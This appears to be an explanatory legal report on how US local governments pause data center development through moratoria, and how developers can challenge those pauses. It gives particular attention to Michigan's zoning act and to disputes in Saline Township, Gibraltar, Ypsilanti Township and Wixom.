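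A developer who defeats a moratorium on procedural grounds may gain little, because the council can often hold the hearing it skipped and adopt the same moratorium again. The ruling helps most when the developer can file a complete application before the council acts again, in a state that reviews applications under the rules in effect when they were filed.

### Do the findings support the pause?

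Findings are the written reasons that a governing body adopts along with a moratorium. In most states they do not have to be very strong, because courts treat a moratorium as a legislative decision and uphold it if its reasonableness is "fairly debatable". Statutes in California, North Carolina and New Jersey require more.

To adopt a moratorium, a California council must find that there is a current and immediate threat and that approving more permits would cause it. The California Attorney General (2023) reviewed the cases in a letter warning cities not to use urgency ordinances to evade state housing laws. Huntington Park had paused new charter schools, citing at least five inquiries and several serious discussions with school representatives, but an appeals court held in 2019 that inquiries and meetings were not an immediate threat. A court upheld a pause in Sutter County, where a proposed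 plan amendment would have created a community of 140,000 in a county of 65,000. Another court said that a pending permit application would count as an immediate threat because the city would otherwise have had to approve it within 30 days.

Under these cases, a California developer who moves a project closer to approval can also strengthen the city's grounds for an urgency ordinance. Early, informal talks with city staff give the city little basis for one, but an application close to approval can establish the required urgency.

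North Carolina requires a local government to explain its moratorium, but not to show an emergency. A developer can check in an afternoon whether the ordinance includes everything the state requires. The ordinance must describe the problem and say why alternatives would not work. It must also list the approvals it suspends, say how suspending them will help, justify its end date, and give a schedule for what the local government will do in the meantime.

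New Jersey's test is the strictest of the three. In 1988, Middletown Township stopped considering major subdivisions and site plans for six months after some residents had low water pressure. The county health officer wrote that having seven weeks of raw water in the reservoir was an imminent hazard. Water company officials had already told the township that there was no shortage of raw water and that the problem was pumping and treatment, partly because nobody had approved new towers and pumping stations. In *NJ Shore Builders v. Mayor* (1989), Judge Peskoe struck down the moratorium because the health officer's opinion lacked factual support. She added that the moratorium would not have addressed the danger anyway, since projects at the site plan stage were unlikely to use any water within six months. The same objection would apply to a moratorium based on fears about a data center's future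 water or power demand.

A New Jersey town needs proof of a health emergency to stop data centers for six months, but courts normally review permanent zoning changes under the more forgiving "debatable" standard. Towns there have therefore gone straight to permanent bans. *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers* (Hayes, 2026) counted more than 25 by August. Matthew Hale, a political scientist at Seton Hall University, told Gothamist that the bans are on firm legal ground, but a developer suing Andover Township calls the town's reversal of its earlier zoning arbitrary.

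### Is the length limited and tied to a work plan?

In California, the first urgency ordinance lasts 45 days. A council can extend it by 10 months and 15 days, for a total of about a year, and then by one more year. If the council held a hearing before the first vote, it may instead make a single extension of 22 months and 15 days. Monterey Park followed the first pattern. Its council extended the pause by 10.5 months, according to *Data Centers and Land Use*, an alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Ten days before each expiry, a council must issue a written report on what it has done about the problem that prompted the moratorium. It cannot start over with a new urgency ordinance unless different circumstances justify one.

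Minnesota initially limits a city's moratorium to one year. Bommarito gives about 30 months as the possible total with extensions, but few data center moratoria could last that long. Except on land affected by an airport plan, a city can extend a moratorium only if it is waiting for another agency's required approval, if another legally required process is unfinished, or if it had no comprehensive plan when the moratorium began. A city can't get an extension just because its study is late. Counties have more latitude under a separate statute, the Minnesota Legislature's *394.34 Interim Zoning*, which allows one year and one renewal of up to a year.

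North Carolina sets no maximum length for a moratorium, but it may last no longer than the problem reasonably requires. A local government can extend a moratorium only if it has taken all the reasonable and feasible steps it promised in the original ordinance and new facts justify the extra time. A county that published a schedule and ignored it would have trouble meeting that test.

Even without such a statute, courts expect local governments to carry out the study. The Minnesota Supreme Court held in *Almquist v. Town of Marshan* (1976) that a moratorium is valid if the town adopts it in good faith for a limited time, studies the issue promptly and then acts on the results. About 64% of the moratorium texts that Bommarito analyzed state an intention to study. A developer's lawyer would ask for proof that the study began, such as a consultant's contract, meeting minutes or a draft ordinance.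 If none of these exists after several months, the case against the moratorium is considerably stronger than it was on the first day.

### Does the project already have a vested right?

A valid moratorium can still be unlawful as applied to a project if the developer has a vested right, which is a legal right to finish the project under the old rules. States disagree about when a developer gains this right, and Vorys describes three main approaches. The table applies them to a developer that has filed a complete building permit application and spent $10 million on land and engineering, but has no permit when the moratorium begins.

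| When the right vests | What the developer needs | Is this developer protected? |
|---|---|---|
| At application | A complete application that meets the existing rules | Yes |
| At permit | An issued permit or similar approval | No |
| At permit plus reliance | An approval, and substantial good-faith spending based on it | No |

Vorys cites decisions from Washington, Ohio, New York and Delaware to show how much the rules vary. Washington and Ohio law can protect a developer from the time of application, while New York courts also look for a permit and substantial spending in reliance on it. New York's rule is hard on data center developers because they spend so much on land, engineering and utility coordination before they have any government approval, and that spending cannot have been made in reliance on a permit. Protection under the old rules from the time of application does little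 for a developer who needs a rezoning, because those rules do not allow the project.

A state may combine several rules. North Carolina exempts a project from a moratorium if it has a valid building permit, if officials have accepted its special use permit application as complete, or if the developer has made substantial expenditures in good-faith reliance on an earlier approval. It also exempts certain approved site plans, and subdivision plats that officials accepted for review before they called the hearing on the moratorium. Other complete applications must wait. When processing resumes, the state's permit choice rule generally lets the applicant choose between the rules in force at filing and the new ones, so the moratorium delays these projects but may not change the standards they must meet.

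In Pennsylvania, a pending application's protection from later zoning changes depends on the kind of application. A statute quoted by the law firm Babst Calland entitles applicants for subdivision or land development approval to a decision under the ordinances "as they stood at the time the application was duly filed". Applicants for building permits have less protection because, as Zappala noted in *Naylor*, a municipality may refuse a permit if it had already advertised a conflicting zoning change when the developer applied.

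Minnesota law gives officials a deadline for deciding zoning requests, usually 60 days, and treats a request as approved if they miss it. An interim ordinance cannot extend that deadline for applications filed before the moratorium took effect, though Bommarito describes a moratorium as suspending it. The city may still be able to refuse such an application within the deadline.

### When does a delay become a taking?

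The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. A regulation can burden land so heavily that it counts as a taking even though the owner keeps the land. In 1987, the Supreme Court held that the government owes compensation for such a taking even if it later repeals the regulation, but the Court did not decide whether a moratorium could be a taking.

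In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that a temporary moratorium does not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. The agency had stopped development near Lake Tahoe for about 32 months, under two successive moratoria, while it wrote a regional plan. Owners argued that the agency automatically owed them compensation because they had lost all use of their land during those months. The Court held that judges must consider the property over its whole life, including the years after the pause ends, and cannot treat the paused months as a separate piece of property that lost all its value. It reserved automatic compensation for rules that permanently remove all economic use.

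For everything short of that, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978):

- the economic impact on the owner
- how far the rule interferes with expectations that the owner had reasonably invested in
- the character of the government's action, such as whether it applies broadly or targets one owner

A challenge to a one-year pause is weak on the economic factor because the owner keeps most of the land's value. Suppose a site is worth $20 million if the owner can build now, and a moratorium delays construction by a year. At a discount rate of 10%, the site is worth about $18.2 million today, a loss of about $1.8 million, or 9%. The real loss may be smaller, since most of these pauses leave the owner free to build a warehouse or factory. It may also be larger if a tenant leaves or the project loses its place in line for grid power. The calculation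 assumes that the new rules will allow the project. If they don't, most of the loss comes from the permanent rules, and the owner would have to challenge those.

The other two factors usually favor the government as well. A developer who bought land that needed a rezoning could not count on getting one. A developer has a stronger claim to have expected to build if the existing zoning allowed data centers by right and the developer had already paid for engineering and permits. A pause looks like planning if it covers all data centers in a county, but like an attempt to stop one owner if it affects a single parcel. According to Bommarito, studies consistently find that owners win only a small minority of *Penn Central* cases.

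Repeated extensions weaken the government's position. On the same assumptions, a two-year delay costs about $3.5 million, or 17%, and a three-year delay about $5 million, or 25%. Those losses alone would probably not amount to a taking. But the *Tahoe-Sierra* majority suggested that courts should view moratoria of more than a year with "special skepticism", and it gave weight to the agency's diligence and good faith. Each renewal without visible progress makes diligence and good faith harder to show, and makes it easier for the owner to argue that the pause has become a ban.

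To lower the risk, Columbia Law School suggests that a municipality keep the pause short, apply it only to future applications, and add a hardship exemption for owners who can show that the pause has removed all beneficial use of their land. The exemption lets officials deal with the most sympathetic cases before they reach a court.

### Due process, equal protection and interstate commerce

Due process requires a moratorium to have a rational connection to a legitimate public purpose, such as studying noise, water use or grid capacity. The developer has to prove that no such connection exists, a burden Bommarito calls "nearly insurmountable" in practice. Vorys argues that a due process claim is stronger when political pressure drove the decision more than planning did, but elected officials are supposed to respond to residents, and a crowded hearing does not make a study irrational. The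 claim becomes realistic if the record contains no planning purpose, or shows that officials meant to stop one landowner.

Equal protection applies when a government treats similar land uses or owners differently. A developer could object that a county paused data centers while it kept approving warehouses. The county would then need only a rational reason for the distinction, and it could cite data centers' electricity demand, cooling equipment and backup generators. A "class of one" claim, which the Supreme Court recognized in *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), is more promising. The developer must show that officials intentionally treated it differently from a similar owner without a rational basis. If a county approved one campus on ordinary conditions and adopted a moratorium as soon as a second company applied, the second company might have a case. It would struggle to prove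 that the two projects were alike, since the county could point to differences in size, water source or distance from homes. The county could also argue that the first project revealed the need for better rules.

The dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that courts have drawn from Congress's power over interstate commerce, bars states and localities from discriminating against that commerce or burdening it excessively. Vorys reasons that data centers serve customers across state lines and depend on regional power and fiber networks. A moratorium that does not discriminate still fails the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. That would be hard to show for a typical pause, because it stops local and out-of-state developers alike and a cloud company can serve the same customers from another county.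 A developer would have a better argument if a county exempted local companies from its pause. Bommarito does not include the commerce clause in his list of constitutional limits on moratoria.

### How many of the 2026 pauses are vulnerable?

In its alert, Vorys does not quantify "many" or name any data center moratorium that a court has struck down. The best evidence for its view is Bommarito's review of moratorium texts. About 77% of them contain no exemptions, and only about one in five has the detailed findings that he says courts expect.

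A poorly drafted moratorium can still be lawful. The lack of exemptions is a legal problem mainly when a moratorium covers a project with a vested right, and a court can protect that project while leaving the moratorium in place for everyone else. Thin findings could invalidate a moratorium in North Carolina, where a statute lists what the ordinance must contain, but might be enough in a state where courts ask only whether the decision was reasonable. Vorys's arguments about authority, procedure and vested rights are therefore more convincing than its constitutional arguments. Columbia Law School is realistic about the same weak points, and warns cities without a statute expressly authorizing moratoria to study their state's case law before relying on general powers.

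The legal risk differs considerably among three of the pauses that Columbia Law School uses as examples. Eagan's fits a statute that expressly allows a one-year halt. Harvey County, Kansas, adopted its pause by resolution, and if it runs its full term of almost three years, it will outlast the 32 months at issue in *Tahoe-Sierra*. DeKalb County's original 100-day pause was much shorter, but it froze certificates of occupancy, so a developer with a finished building and no certificate would have had a strong claim to a vested right.

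## Finding a way through Michigan's local pauses

No Michigan statute authorizes or forbids local moratoria on development. Developers have to work from a few court decisions, the state zoning act, and dozens of local texts whose terms can differ from one township to the next.

### Why developers came, and why the rules are so local

In December 2024, Michigan exempted large "enterprise" data centers from its sales and use taxes. That law prompted the wave of proposals, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Local Government Considerations in Hyperscale Data Center Development* (2026). To qualify, a developer must invest $250 million, provide 30 jobs that pay 150% of the region's median wage, and meet clean energy requirements, according to *Data Center Zoning Considerations* (Anema, 2026), a lawyer's presentation to the Michigan Townships Association.

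The tax rate is 6%, so the exemption saves about $60 million on every $1 billion of equipment. Operators replace servers often, and they save again each time until the exemption ends in 2050. The jobs requirement is low for a project this size, though data centers don't employ many people. Anema notes that Switch's campus of more than 700,000 square feet in Gaines Township had 46 workers in June 2025.

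Developers also look for sites near a fast fiber connection and a transmission line with enough capacity, according to the Graham Sustainability Institute's *What Michigan Local Governments Should Know About Data Centers* (2026). They often settle on farmland, which is relatively cheap. One campus in Saline Township, near Ann Arbor, would need 1,400 megawatts of power, and all of Michigan's power plants together had a capacity of just over 32,000 megawatts in 2024.

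Local governments in Michigan decide where data centers can be built, and no state agency chooses the sites. The Michigan Public Service Commission regulates utilities' rates and their contracts with data centers, while the state's environmental department regulates large water withdrawals and pollution. Many of the local governments are tiny. Brian Connolly, a land use lawyer who teaches at the University of Michigan, told Planet Detroit, a local news site, that rural townships face "a significant resource constraint" when they try to write data center rules.

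### How many communities paused, and on what terms

On February 27, 2026, WKAR's *Michigan Data Center Tracker* (2026) listed 25 communities with confirmed moratoria, though it gave the number as "27+" elsewhere on the page. Even that was low, since the list omitted Genoa Township, which had paused data centers and cryptocurrency mining on February 2, as Mathews (2026) reported in *Data Center Moratorium Enacted In Genoa Township*. Bommarito's count reached 34 in April, and Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking* later found at least 52. The latest figure, more than 50, comes from an August 25 video by the law firm Dykema, *Can You Still Develop a Data Center in Michigan?* (2026). The last two counts cover every community that has adopted a pause, so they may include some pauses that have expired.

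Twelve of the 25 moratoria on WKAR's list were for about six months and nine were for a year. Lenox Township chose four months with an option to extend, and Manchester Township chose two years. South Lyon's council had planned on six months but doubled the term to match neighboring Northville, according to *City of South Lyon Adopts 12-Month Moratorium on Data Center Applications* (Rajkovic, 2026). Matching a neighbor is a poor legal justification because a court would ask how long South Lyon itself needed for the work, but it is understandable, since a developer turned away from one town may try the next.

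A moratorium's terms matter as much as its length. The table is based on Wixom's resolution, Fruitland Township's *Data Center Moratorium Ordinance* (2026), Marengo Township's *Ordinance Establishing Data Center Moratorium* (2026) and news reports on the other two.

| Community | Adopted | Length | What stops | Extension or exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibraltar | March 9, 2026 | One year | Establishing, using or approving any data center | Waiver |
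| Wixom | March 24, 2026, by resolution | Six months | Establishing, using or approving any data center | Extension by resolution; waiver |
| Marengo Township | Early 2026, by ordinance | One year | Considering, approving or building data centers | Extension by resolution |
| Fruitland Township | August 2026, by ordinance | Six months, or until new rules take effect | Accepting or processing applications | Extension by resolution |
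| Lyon Township | March 2, 2026 | To September 8 | New applications | An approved project continues |

In Lyon Township, the pause came too late to stop Project Flex, an already approved campus of 1.8 million square feet that some residents opposed. Gibraltar and Wixom, by contrast, each stopped a project that a developer had already proposed.

Two townships made opposite choices in the same week of May. On Monday, Lowell Township's board voted 5-2 against a moratorium, although Microsoft was considering a $1 billion campus there and many residents had asked for a pause. Some in the audience booed and called for recalls. The next day, Meridian Township's board unanimously adopted a six-month pause despite having received no proposals. According to Michigan Public's *Why one Michigan township just rejected data centers*, Lowell then set up a committee to draft an ordinance, and Meridian planned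 to use its six months for the same purpose. Because Lowell had no moratorium, Microsoft could keep refining its application there while the committee worked.

### What the zoning act says about pauses

MSU Extension's *A zoning moratorium should only be done with caution*, a Michigan State University guide for local officials, states that no Michigan statute authorizes moratoria, but courts have tolerated short ones. In 1973 the Michigan Court of Appeals declined to void a limited halt on building permits in one district of Grand Rapids. In 1977 it found nothing legally objectionable in a township's brief moratorium on all sewer connections. In 2005 a federal appeals court upheld a moratorium in Van Buren Township as "of a reasonably short duration". That moratorium lasted 182 days, the same length as Lansing's July 2026 pause.

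A second guide, MSU Extension's *Caution*, suggests that the power may be implied in section 201 of the state zoning act, which lets local governments regulate land development to promote public health, safety and welfare. It recommends a limit of six months, with perhaps one extension of up to six months based on newly stated facts. MSU Extension expects courts to be skeptical of any pause longer than a year, which would put Manchester Township's two-year pause at risk.

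Some lawyers see firmer authority in the act's provision for interim zoning. Dalton and Tomich's *What Are Zoning Moratoriums?* (2026) concludes that a moratorium can last three years because section 404 allows an interim ordinance for one year, with up to two years of renewals. That is hard to accept because the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Zoning Enabling Act* (2006) allows interim zoning while a local government prepares "an initial zoning ordinance". That wording fits a township that has never had zoning, but not Wixom and Gibraltar, which are amending existing codes.

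The distinction also affects when a pause can begin. Under section 404, a board can give an interim ordinance immediate effect, while an ordinary zoning amendment takes effect no sooner than seven days after the local government publishes notice. Gibraltar and Wixom made their pauses effective immediately. If a court treated either one as a zoning amendment, the city would have to explain why it skipped the waiting period. Months later, that defect would be of little use to a developer unless it could have obtained a permit and started building in those few days.

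Michigan courts have also left room to argue over whether a council can adopt a moratorium by resolution. In *McCarthy v. Village of Marcellus* (1971), the Court of Appeals held that a council cannot suspend an ordinance by an act "of less dignity" than the ordinance itself. On that reasoning, Wixom needed an ordinance, because its council used a resolution to suspend the zoning code's existing permission for data processing in several districts. But the Michigan Supreme Court wrote in *Rollingwood Homeowners Corp. v. City of Flint* (1971) that what matters is the effect of an action, and that resolutions suit short-term purposes. Appeals courts have since upheld some moratoria adopted by resolution. The argument against a resolution gets stronger with each extension, because the measure looks less temporary.

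### The ban on exclusionary zoning

Section 207 of the act (MCL 125.3207) limits how far a local government can restrict data centers once the pause ends. Michigan has had such a rule since 1978, when the usual complaint was that communities kept out mobile home parks. A developer who uses it to challenge a data center rule has to establish several things.

The rule applies only to a zoning ordinance or zoning decision. A vote against a rezoning can plausibly count as a decision. The Citizens Research Council applies the rule to moratoria too, although a local government could argue that a moratorium adopted as a general health and safety measure isn't zoning.

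The ordinance or decision must have the effect of "totally prohibiting the establishment of a land use" within the community. A township that allows data centers in one district would normally be safe. But because the test is the ordinance's effect, a developer could still argue total prohibition if the district has no land for sale or the standards are so strict that nobody could meet them. Anema had seen no Michigan case that treated overregulation of data centers as exclusionary, but he warned townships against "de facto" bans. A six-month pause is a weak example of total prohibition because it ends, though the example is stronger if the council keeps renewing the pause.

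There must also be a demonstrated need for the use, either in the community or in "the surrounding area within the state". This requirement is the hardest for a hyperscale developer to meet, because data centers hundreds of miles away can provide the cloud services that people in Michigan use, and hyperscale campuses generally serve national or regional customers, according to the Graham Sustainability Institute. A developer could answer that a signed tenant and a utility's request for capacity prove the need. Michael Homier, a lawyer who advises municipalities, asked Bridge Michigan whether data centers meet a demonstrated need at all. The Citizens Research Council says nobody has directly litigated the question.

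Even a proven need is not enough if the community has no appropriate location for the use, or if the use is unlawful. A built-out suburb such as Sterling Heights, which had no 200-acre site, has a good chance of showing that it lacks an appropriate location. That would be harder for a township with thousands of acres of flat farmland and a transmission line.

Township lawyers who say that Michigan law forbids a ban are giving sensible advice about risk, but they overstate the statute, which forbids a total ban only when there is a demonstrated need and a suitable place. Homier told Michigan Public that some communities may lack suitable land or resources for a data center.

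### A strict rule on vested rights

Michigan's vesting rule is among the strictest for developers of those described in the previous section, because it requires construction as well as a permit. In *City of Lansing v. Dawley* (1929), an owner with a valid permit had spent time and money preparing to build. The Michigan Supreme Court held that this did not protect the project, because the owner had done no substantial construction before the city changed its rules.

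In *Schubiner v. West Bloomfield Township*, owners tried to loosen that rule by arguing that site plan approval and preparatory work should be enough, and that courts had since backed away from *Dawley*. But in *Heath Township v. Sall*, which concerned a planned mobile home park, the Supreme Court repeated that a permit alone does not give an owner vested rights. The owner must also have begun substantial construction, and courts decide case by case what counts as substantial.

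A data center developer can spend tens of millions of dollars without meeting that test. By February 2026, the developers of the Saline Township campus had paid the utility DTE a nonrefundable deposit of $40 million and ordered $2 billion of specialized equipment, their attorney told Planet Detroit. Under *Dawley*, neither sum would protect a project whose builders had not broken ground.

### What the law firms advised, and how townships answered

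In *Michigan's Data Center Moment*, an alert published on February 19, 2026, the Michigan law firm Varnum told developers that a moratorium "is not necessarily a dead end". Varnum explained that the strength of any pause depends on its wording, findings, procedure and factual background. It acknowledged that municipalities use moratoria to review their zoning, but also to delay or discourage projects they oppose. It advised developers to work on zoning, environmental permits, power contracts, land purchases and tax incentives at the same time, because handling them one after another often causes delays.

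Varnum's legal summary is accurate, but it names no pause that the firm considers invalid and cites no case, so a developer learns that challenges are possible but not how often they succeed. Varnum also advises developers to do everything at once without mentioning the financial risk. Spending on power and engineering during a pause saves time if the township later approves the project, but gives the developer no legal protection if it refuses. Refundable deposits and options to buy land therefore suit that situation better than outright purchases.

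Six months later, Dykema lawyer Sam Kilberg recommended researching each site more deeply, talking with local officials earlier, and searching several regions at once. Dykema described the pauses as a demand for predictable standards and "not opposition to development". That fairly describes Meridian Township's board, but not the Lowell residents who wanted their township to be known for beating a data center. A developer who takes it literally could misjudge a hostile community.

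Catherine Mullhaupt of the Michigan Townships Association told Michigan Public that everybody new to the subject begins by asking "can't we just say no?" The association advises townships to write rules instead. Anema tells them that moratoria "buy time" but are not a long-term strategy. He suggests allowing data centers somewhere in the township as a special land use, Michigan's term for a conditional use, with measurable standards for noise, cooling, lighting and traffic. He also suggests basing objections on infrastructure limits, because a general appeal to rural character is harder to defend. The association's *MTA sample data center ordinance now available* offers members a starting text, which should help townships that cannot afford a consultant.

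Christopher Patterson, a lawyer who works with municipalities, told Michigan Public that officials usually start by going back to the master plan, the long-range document that zoning is based on, and then choose districts and write standards. They also study water, electricity and noise. Patterson called six months to a year "a pretty tight timeline" for all this, though he thought courts would generally accept a pause of that length.

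The two sides' lawyers agree on more than their clients do. Both expect data centers to be legal somewhere in most communities and want written standards, but they differ on how demanding the standards should be and how long a community may take. The Citizens Research Council says Michigan's grid has room for only a limited number of hyperscale campuses before it needs more generation, so a township that delays long enough may see the demand move elsewhere. The Council presents this as a reason to go slowly, but warns that a township might later regret losing the tax revenue.

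### Checking one site

The statutes, cases and advice lead to a series of checks that a developer can make before spending much on a Michigan site.

1. Find out which government zones the land. Some municipalities have no zoning of their own. One that is writing its first ordinance can use interim zoning, with up to three years of delay.
2. Get the adopted text of the moratorium and the proof of publication. Note whether it is an ordinance or a resolution, when it ends, whether it covers applications already on file, and whether officials can grant a waiver.
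3. Read the zoning as it stood the day before the pause. If data centers were a by-right use, the pause is the main obstacle. If the site needs a rezoning, the board could refuse the project anyway, and defeating the pause would achieve little.
4. Compare the project's progress with the vesting rule. Without a building permit and substantial construction, assume that the new rules will apply.
5. Look for evidence that the promised study is under way. Take part in the hearings, because the standards adopted there will probably outlast the moratorium.
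6. Check whether the community allows data centers anywhere, and gather evidence of need in the surrounding area in case it does not.
7. Ask the electric utility and the water and sewer provider separately whether they can serve the site. They may have limits, or pauses, of their own.

If a project needs rezoning, section 405 of the zoning act lets the landowner offer written conditions, such as a cap on building height or a buffer of farmland. The local government may accept them but may not require the owner to make an offer. A developer can use the pause to find out which conditions would win votes.

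The calendar below shows how long a six-month pause can last in a township that extends it once. The dates are hypothetical, but the intervals after the December vote come from the zoning act.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 11, 2027 | The township board adopts a six-month moratorium |
| January to June | The planning commission reviews the master plan and begins a draft |
| June 28 | The board extends the pause by six months, citing new facts |
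| July 11 | The original term ends and the extension begins |
| October | The planning commission holds a hearing on the draft |
| December 6 | The board adopts the new zoning |
| December 16 | The township publishes notice, five days before the deadline |
| December 23 | The rules take effect, unless a voter has filed notice of a petition |
| January 11, 2028 | The extended moratorium ends |
| January 15, 2028 | Last day to file the petition |

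On this schedule the developer could apply in late December, almost a year after the pause began, and would still need a special land use hearing and site plan review. A referendum could make the wait longer. In townships and counties, any registered voter can file notice within seven days of publication that they intend to petition for a vote. The petition needs signatures equal to 15% of the votes cast there for governor, so a township that cast 1,000 votes would require 150 signatures.

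The notice alone stops the new rules from taking effect until January 15, four days after the moratorium ends. If the petition succeeds, the rules can't take effect before an election. The township would then have to extend the pause beyond a year or go back to its old zoning. It could avoid the four-day gap by publishing by December 12, but it can't rule out an election. The act doesn't subject cities and villages to this kind of referendum, but neighboring landowners there can file a protest petition that raises the vote needed for a zoning amendment to two-thirds.

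### Saline Township: a denial, a lawsuit and a settlement

Saline Township had no moratorium and no rules for data centers in 2025. Related Digital, a development firm, wanted to build a data center campus for Oracle and OpenAI on 575 acres of farmland there, and asked the township to rezone the land for industry. The planning commission recommended against it, and the board refused by 4 votes to 1 on September 10. Two days later, the firm and the landowners sued the township, alleging exclusionary zoning, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*.

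The township settled within five weeks. Attorneys had warned residents and officials that the developers could expand the suit, and the township has only 2,277 people to share the cost of a defense. The consent judgment, filed on October 15, let the project proceed. Planet Detroit (2025) listed what the township received:

- $8 million for area fire services, $4 million for a farmland preservation fund and $2 million for a community investment fund
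- about 200 acres of the site kept as farmland, open space and wetlands
- no use of water for cooling at the site, and a noise limit of 55 decibels
- a fund to pay for decommissioning the campus

Saline Township gave up its power to refuse the data center in a consent judgment, and its residents later lost the chance to vote on the rezoning. The board had rezoned the land for industry to carry out the judgment, which allowed residents to seek a referendum on the change. In January 2026 it unanimously rescinded the rezoning. The township's attorney, David Landry, explained that industrial zoning could let in other industry if the data center ever closed, according to *Saline Twp Rescinds Industrial Zoning, Ends Data Center Referendum Path* (Sheldon, 2026). The project could continue under the consent judgment, but voters no longer had a zoning change to overturn. At the meeting, resident Kathryn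 Haushalter asked whether people were supposed to "just shrug, shut up, and take it", as quoted in ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* (2026).

Haushalter had asked to join the case, alleging that the township never voted in public to settle. A judge denied the request in February. Haushalter and other residents have also filed a separate suit against the township.

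The consent judgment continued to limit the township's choices. Oracle asked for a 12-year, 50% cut in property taxes on a project it now valued at $43 billion. Michigan Public (2026) reported that in July the board approved the cut only for the $4.8 billion valuation mentioned in the settlement, which made the tax break much smaller. Planet Detroit (2026) reported that the board reversed its decision after the township's attorney warned that the cap would violate the judgment and risk damages. The Citizens Research Council estimates that with the full tax break the campus would still pay nearly $50 million a year, including about $3.5 million to the township. As of September 1, the state had not yet decided on the exemption.

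Anema calls Saline a "cautionary tale" and tells townships that rural character and a master plan "will not save you". That is sound practical advice, but it overstates the law, because no court ruled on either defense or on whether anyone needed the data center. Anema says the township's industrial district would have allowed the project, so the township could have argued that it had not totally prohibited data centers. The developers could have answered that no industrial site was large enough. Saline shows what a well-funded lawsuit can do to a small township, but the meaning of section 207 remains unsettled.

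On June 10, 2026, the township adopted its own one-year pause on industrial development while it works on zoning rules, but construction of the campus continued, according to The Sun Times News' *Saline Township Approves Industrial Moratorium as Data Center Work Continues* (2026).

### Gibraltar: an application filed before the pause

The developer Raeden planned a 100-megawatt data center in Gibraltar, a city of just under 5,000 people south of Detroit. It chose an existing building on the former McLouth Steel property, where the zoning permits the use, so it did not need a rezoning. Raeden applied in February 2026. On March 9 the city council adopted a one-year moratorium, which councilmember Kathy LaPointe said would keep the planning commission from "a fast-track decision", Planet Detroit reported.

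Some arguments against rural campuses don't apply to this site, because Raeden would reuse industrial land, cool the computers with a closed loop, and generate most of its own power. But the property is across the road from Humbug Marsh, part of an international wildlife refuge, and some of the equipment would stand on an adjacent Superfund site, which is on the federal list for toxic cleanup. Resident Nick Manolias said that a brief storm in July had cut power in the city for three or four days, and he doubted that the city could supply a data center.

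In March, Raeden's co-founder Jason Green told Planet Detroit that he disliked litigation and that without community support "there's no reason for us to be here". On August 17, Raeden and the landowner, Cal Realty, sued in federal court. According to *Raeden Says Michigan Moratorium Unlawfully Halted Gibraltar Data Center Project* (Oladimeji, 2026), they allege that the city adopted the moratorium "specifically to suspend or defeat review" of their application. Raeden says it is asking for the review promised under the city's existing ordinances.

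The timing helps Raeden show that the council had one project in mind, but it doesn't prove bad faith. Connolly told Planet Detroit that local governments naturally wait to adopt a moratorium until there is a threat that the use is "actually coming to town". Michigan's vesting rule also works against Raeden, because an application is neither a permit nor construction. The company's better arguments are that the city singled it out and denied it a fair process.

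Connolly suspects that Raeden sued to bring the city to the negotiating table, or to have a case already pending if the new rules are unfavorable. The timing supports that view, because the pause is due to end on March 9, 2027, less than seven months after the suit began, and could expire before a judge decides whether it was valid. As of August 25, the city had not responded to the complaint, and Judge Robert White had made no reported ruling on the moratorium.

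### Ypsilanti Township: pausing the connections

The University of Michigan plans to build a data center in Ypsilanti Township with Los Alamos National Laboratory, the federal nuclear weapons lab. In August 2026 the university chose a 144-acre site on Textile Road. Los Alamos has confirmed it will use the data center for nuclear weapons research. The university said the site would store no hazardous nuclear material and would not be a high-value target in a war. Township supervisor Brenda Stumbo called the choice a "travesty of justice" because it ignored residents' environmental concerns.

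An ordinary zoning moratorium might not stop this project. The university is a state institution with its own standing under Michigan's constitution, so it has grounds to argue that local zoning does not bind it. Local officials have therefore targeted the services the data center would need. The area's utility authority adopted a 12-month pause on April 22, according to *Michigan Moratoria* (2026), an online tracker. 404 Media's *Township Fights Nuclear Weapons Data Center by Passing a Moratorium* reported that the township board added a moratorium on electrical infrastructure on August 18.

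The 1977 sewer case partly supports this approach, because the Court of Appeals accepted a township's pause on connections. But that pause was brief and applied to all connections. A year-long measure aimed at data centers is harder to defend as protecting a system's capacity, particularly if the system keeps accepting other large customers. The electrical pause also raises the question of how far a township can interfere with a state-regulated utility. The dispute shows private developers that favorable zoning, or even an exemption from zoning, doesn't guarantee power and water.

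### What happened as the early pauses ran out

The 12 pauses of about six months on WKAR's February list would all have ended by mid-August unless they were extended. Nobody has published a full account of what replaced them, but several communities show the range of outcomes.

Mason, near Lansing, finished fastest, adopting a moratorium on January 6 and lifting it on February 3 after creating a new zoning district. Howell Township extended the six-month pause it had adopted in November 2025, and Dundee Township extended a 90-day pause. The Citizens Research Council cites Howell as a place where a moratorium effectively deterred a developer, which suggests that a pause can stop a project without being tested in court.

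Wixom came closest to the process that municipal lawyers recommend, but a developer still sued the city. In November 2025, four months before adopting the pause, the council asked its planning commission to review the zoning. The city had draft rules by June 3, and the planning commission scheduled a hearing for June 29. The draft would limit data centers to certain districts and require distance from homes, noise studies, proof of utility capacity and decommissioning plans, according to the City of Wixom (2026).

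In July the council unanimously refused to waive the moratorium for Wixom Industrial One, which wanted to build three data center buildings totaling about 519,000 square feet. The company sued in federal court on August 7 (Rajkovic, 2026, *Developer Sues City of Wixom Over Data Center Moratorium*). It claims that the city used its rough site plan to write rules that would exclude any data center, on land already zoned for one. The dates of the study undercut the idea that Wixom invented a reason for its pause, but they don't address the complaint about the rules, which would survive the end of the moratorium. With a month left in the moratorium, the council began reviewing the permanent rules, according to WXYZ's *Wixom City Council takes steps to regulate data centers*. Planet Detroit reported that the city might finish early and lift the pause, which could resolve the lawsuit.

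### The bills in Lansing

A statewide pause would replace this patchwork, at least temporarily. On February 26, 2026, Republican and Democratic members of the Michigan House introduced three bills to halt approvals of new enterprise data centers until April 1, 2027. One sponsor, Dylan Wegela, a Democrat from Garden City, told WKAR that the bills were unlikely to pass easily and were meant to force a debate. Wegela had also introduced House Bill 5396, which would repeal the tax breaks that drew developers to the state. As of March, none of these bills had left committee.

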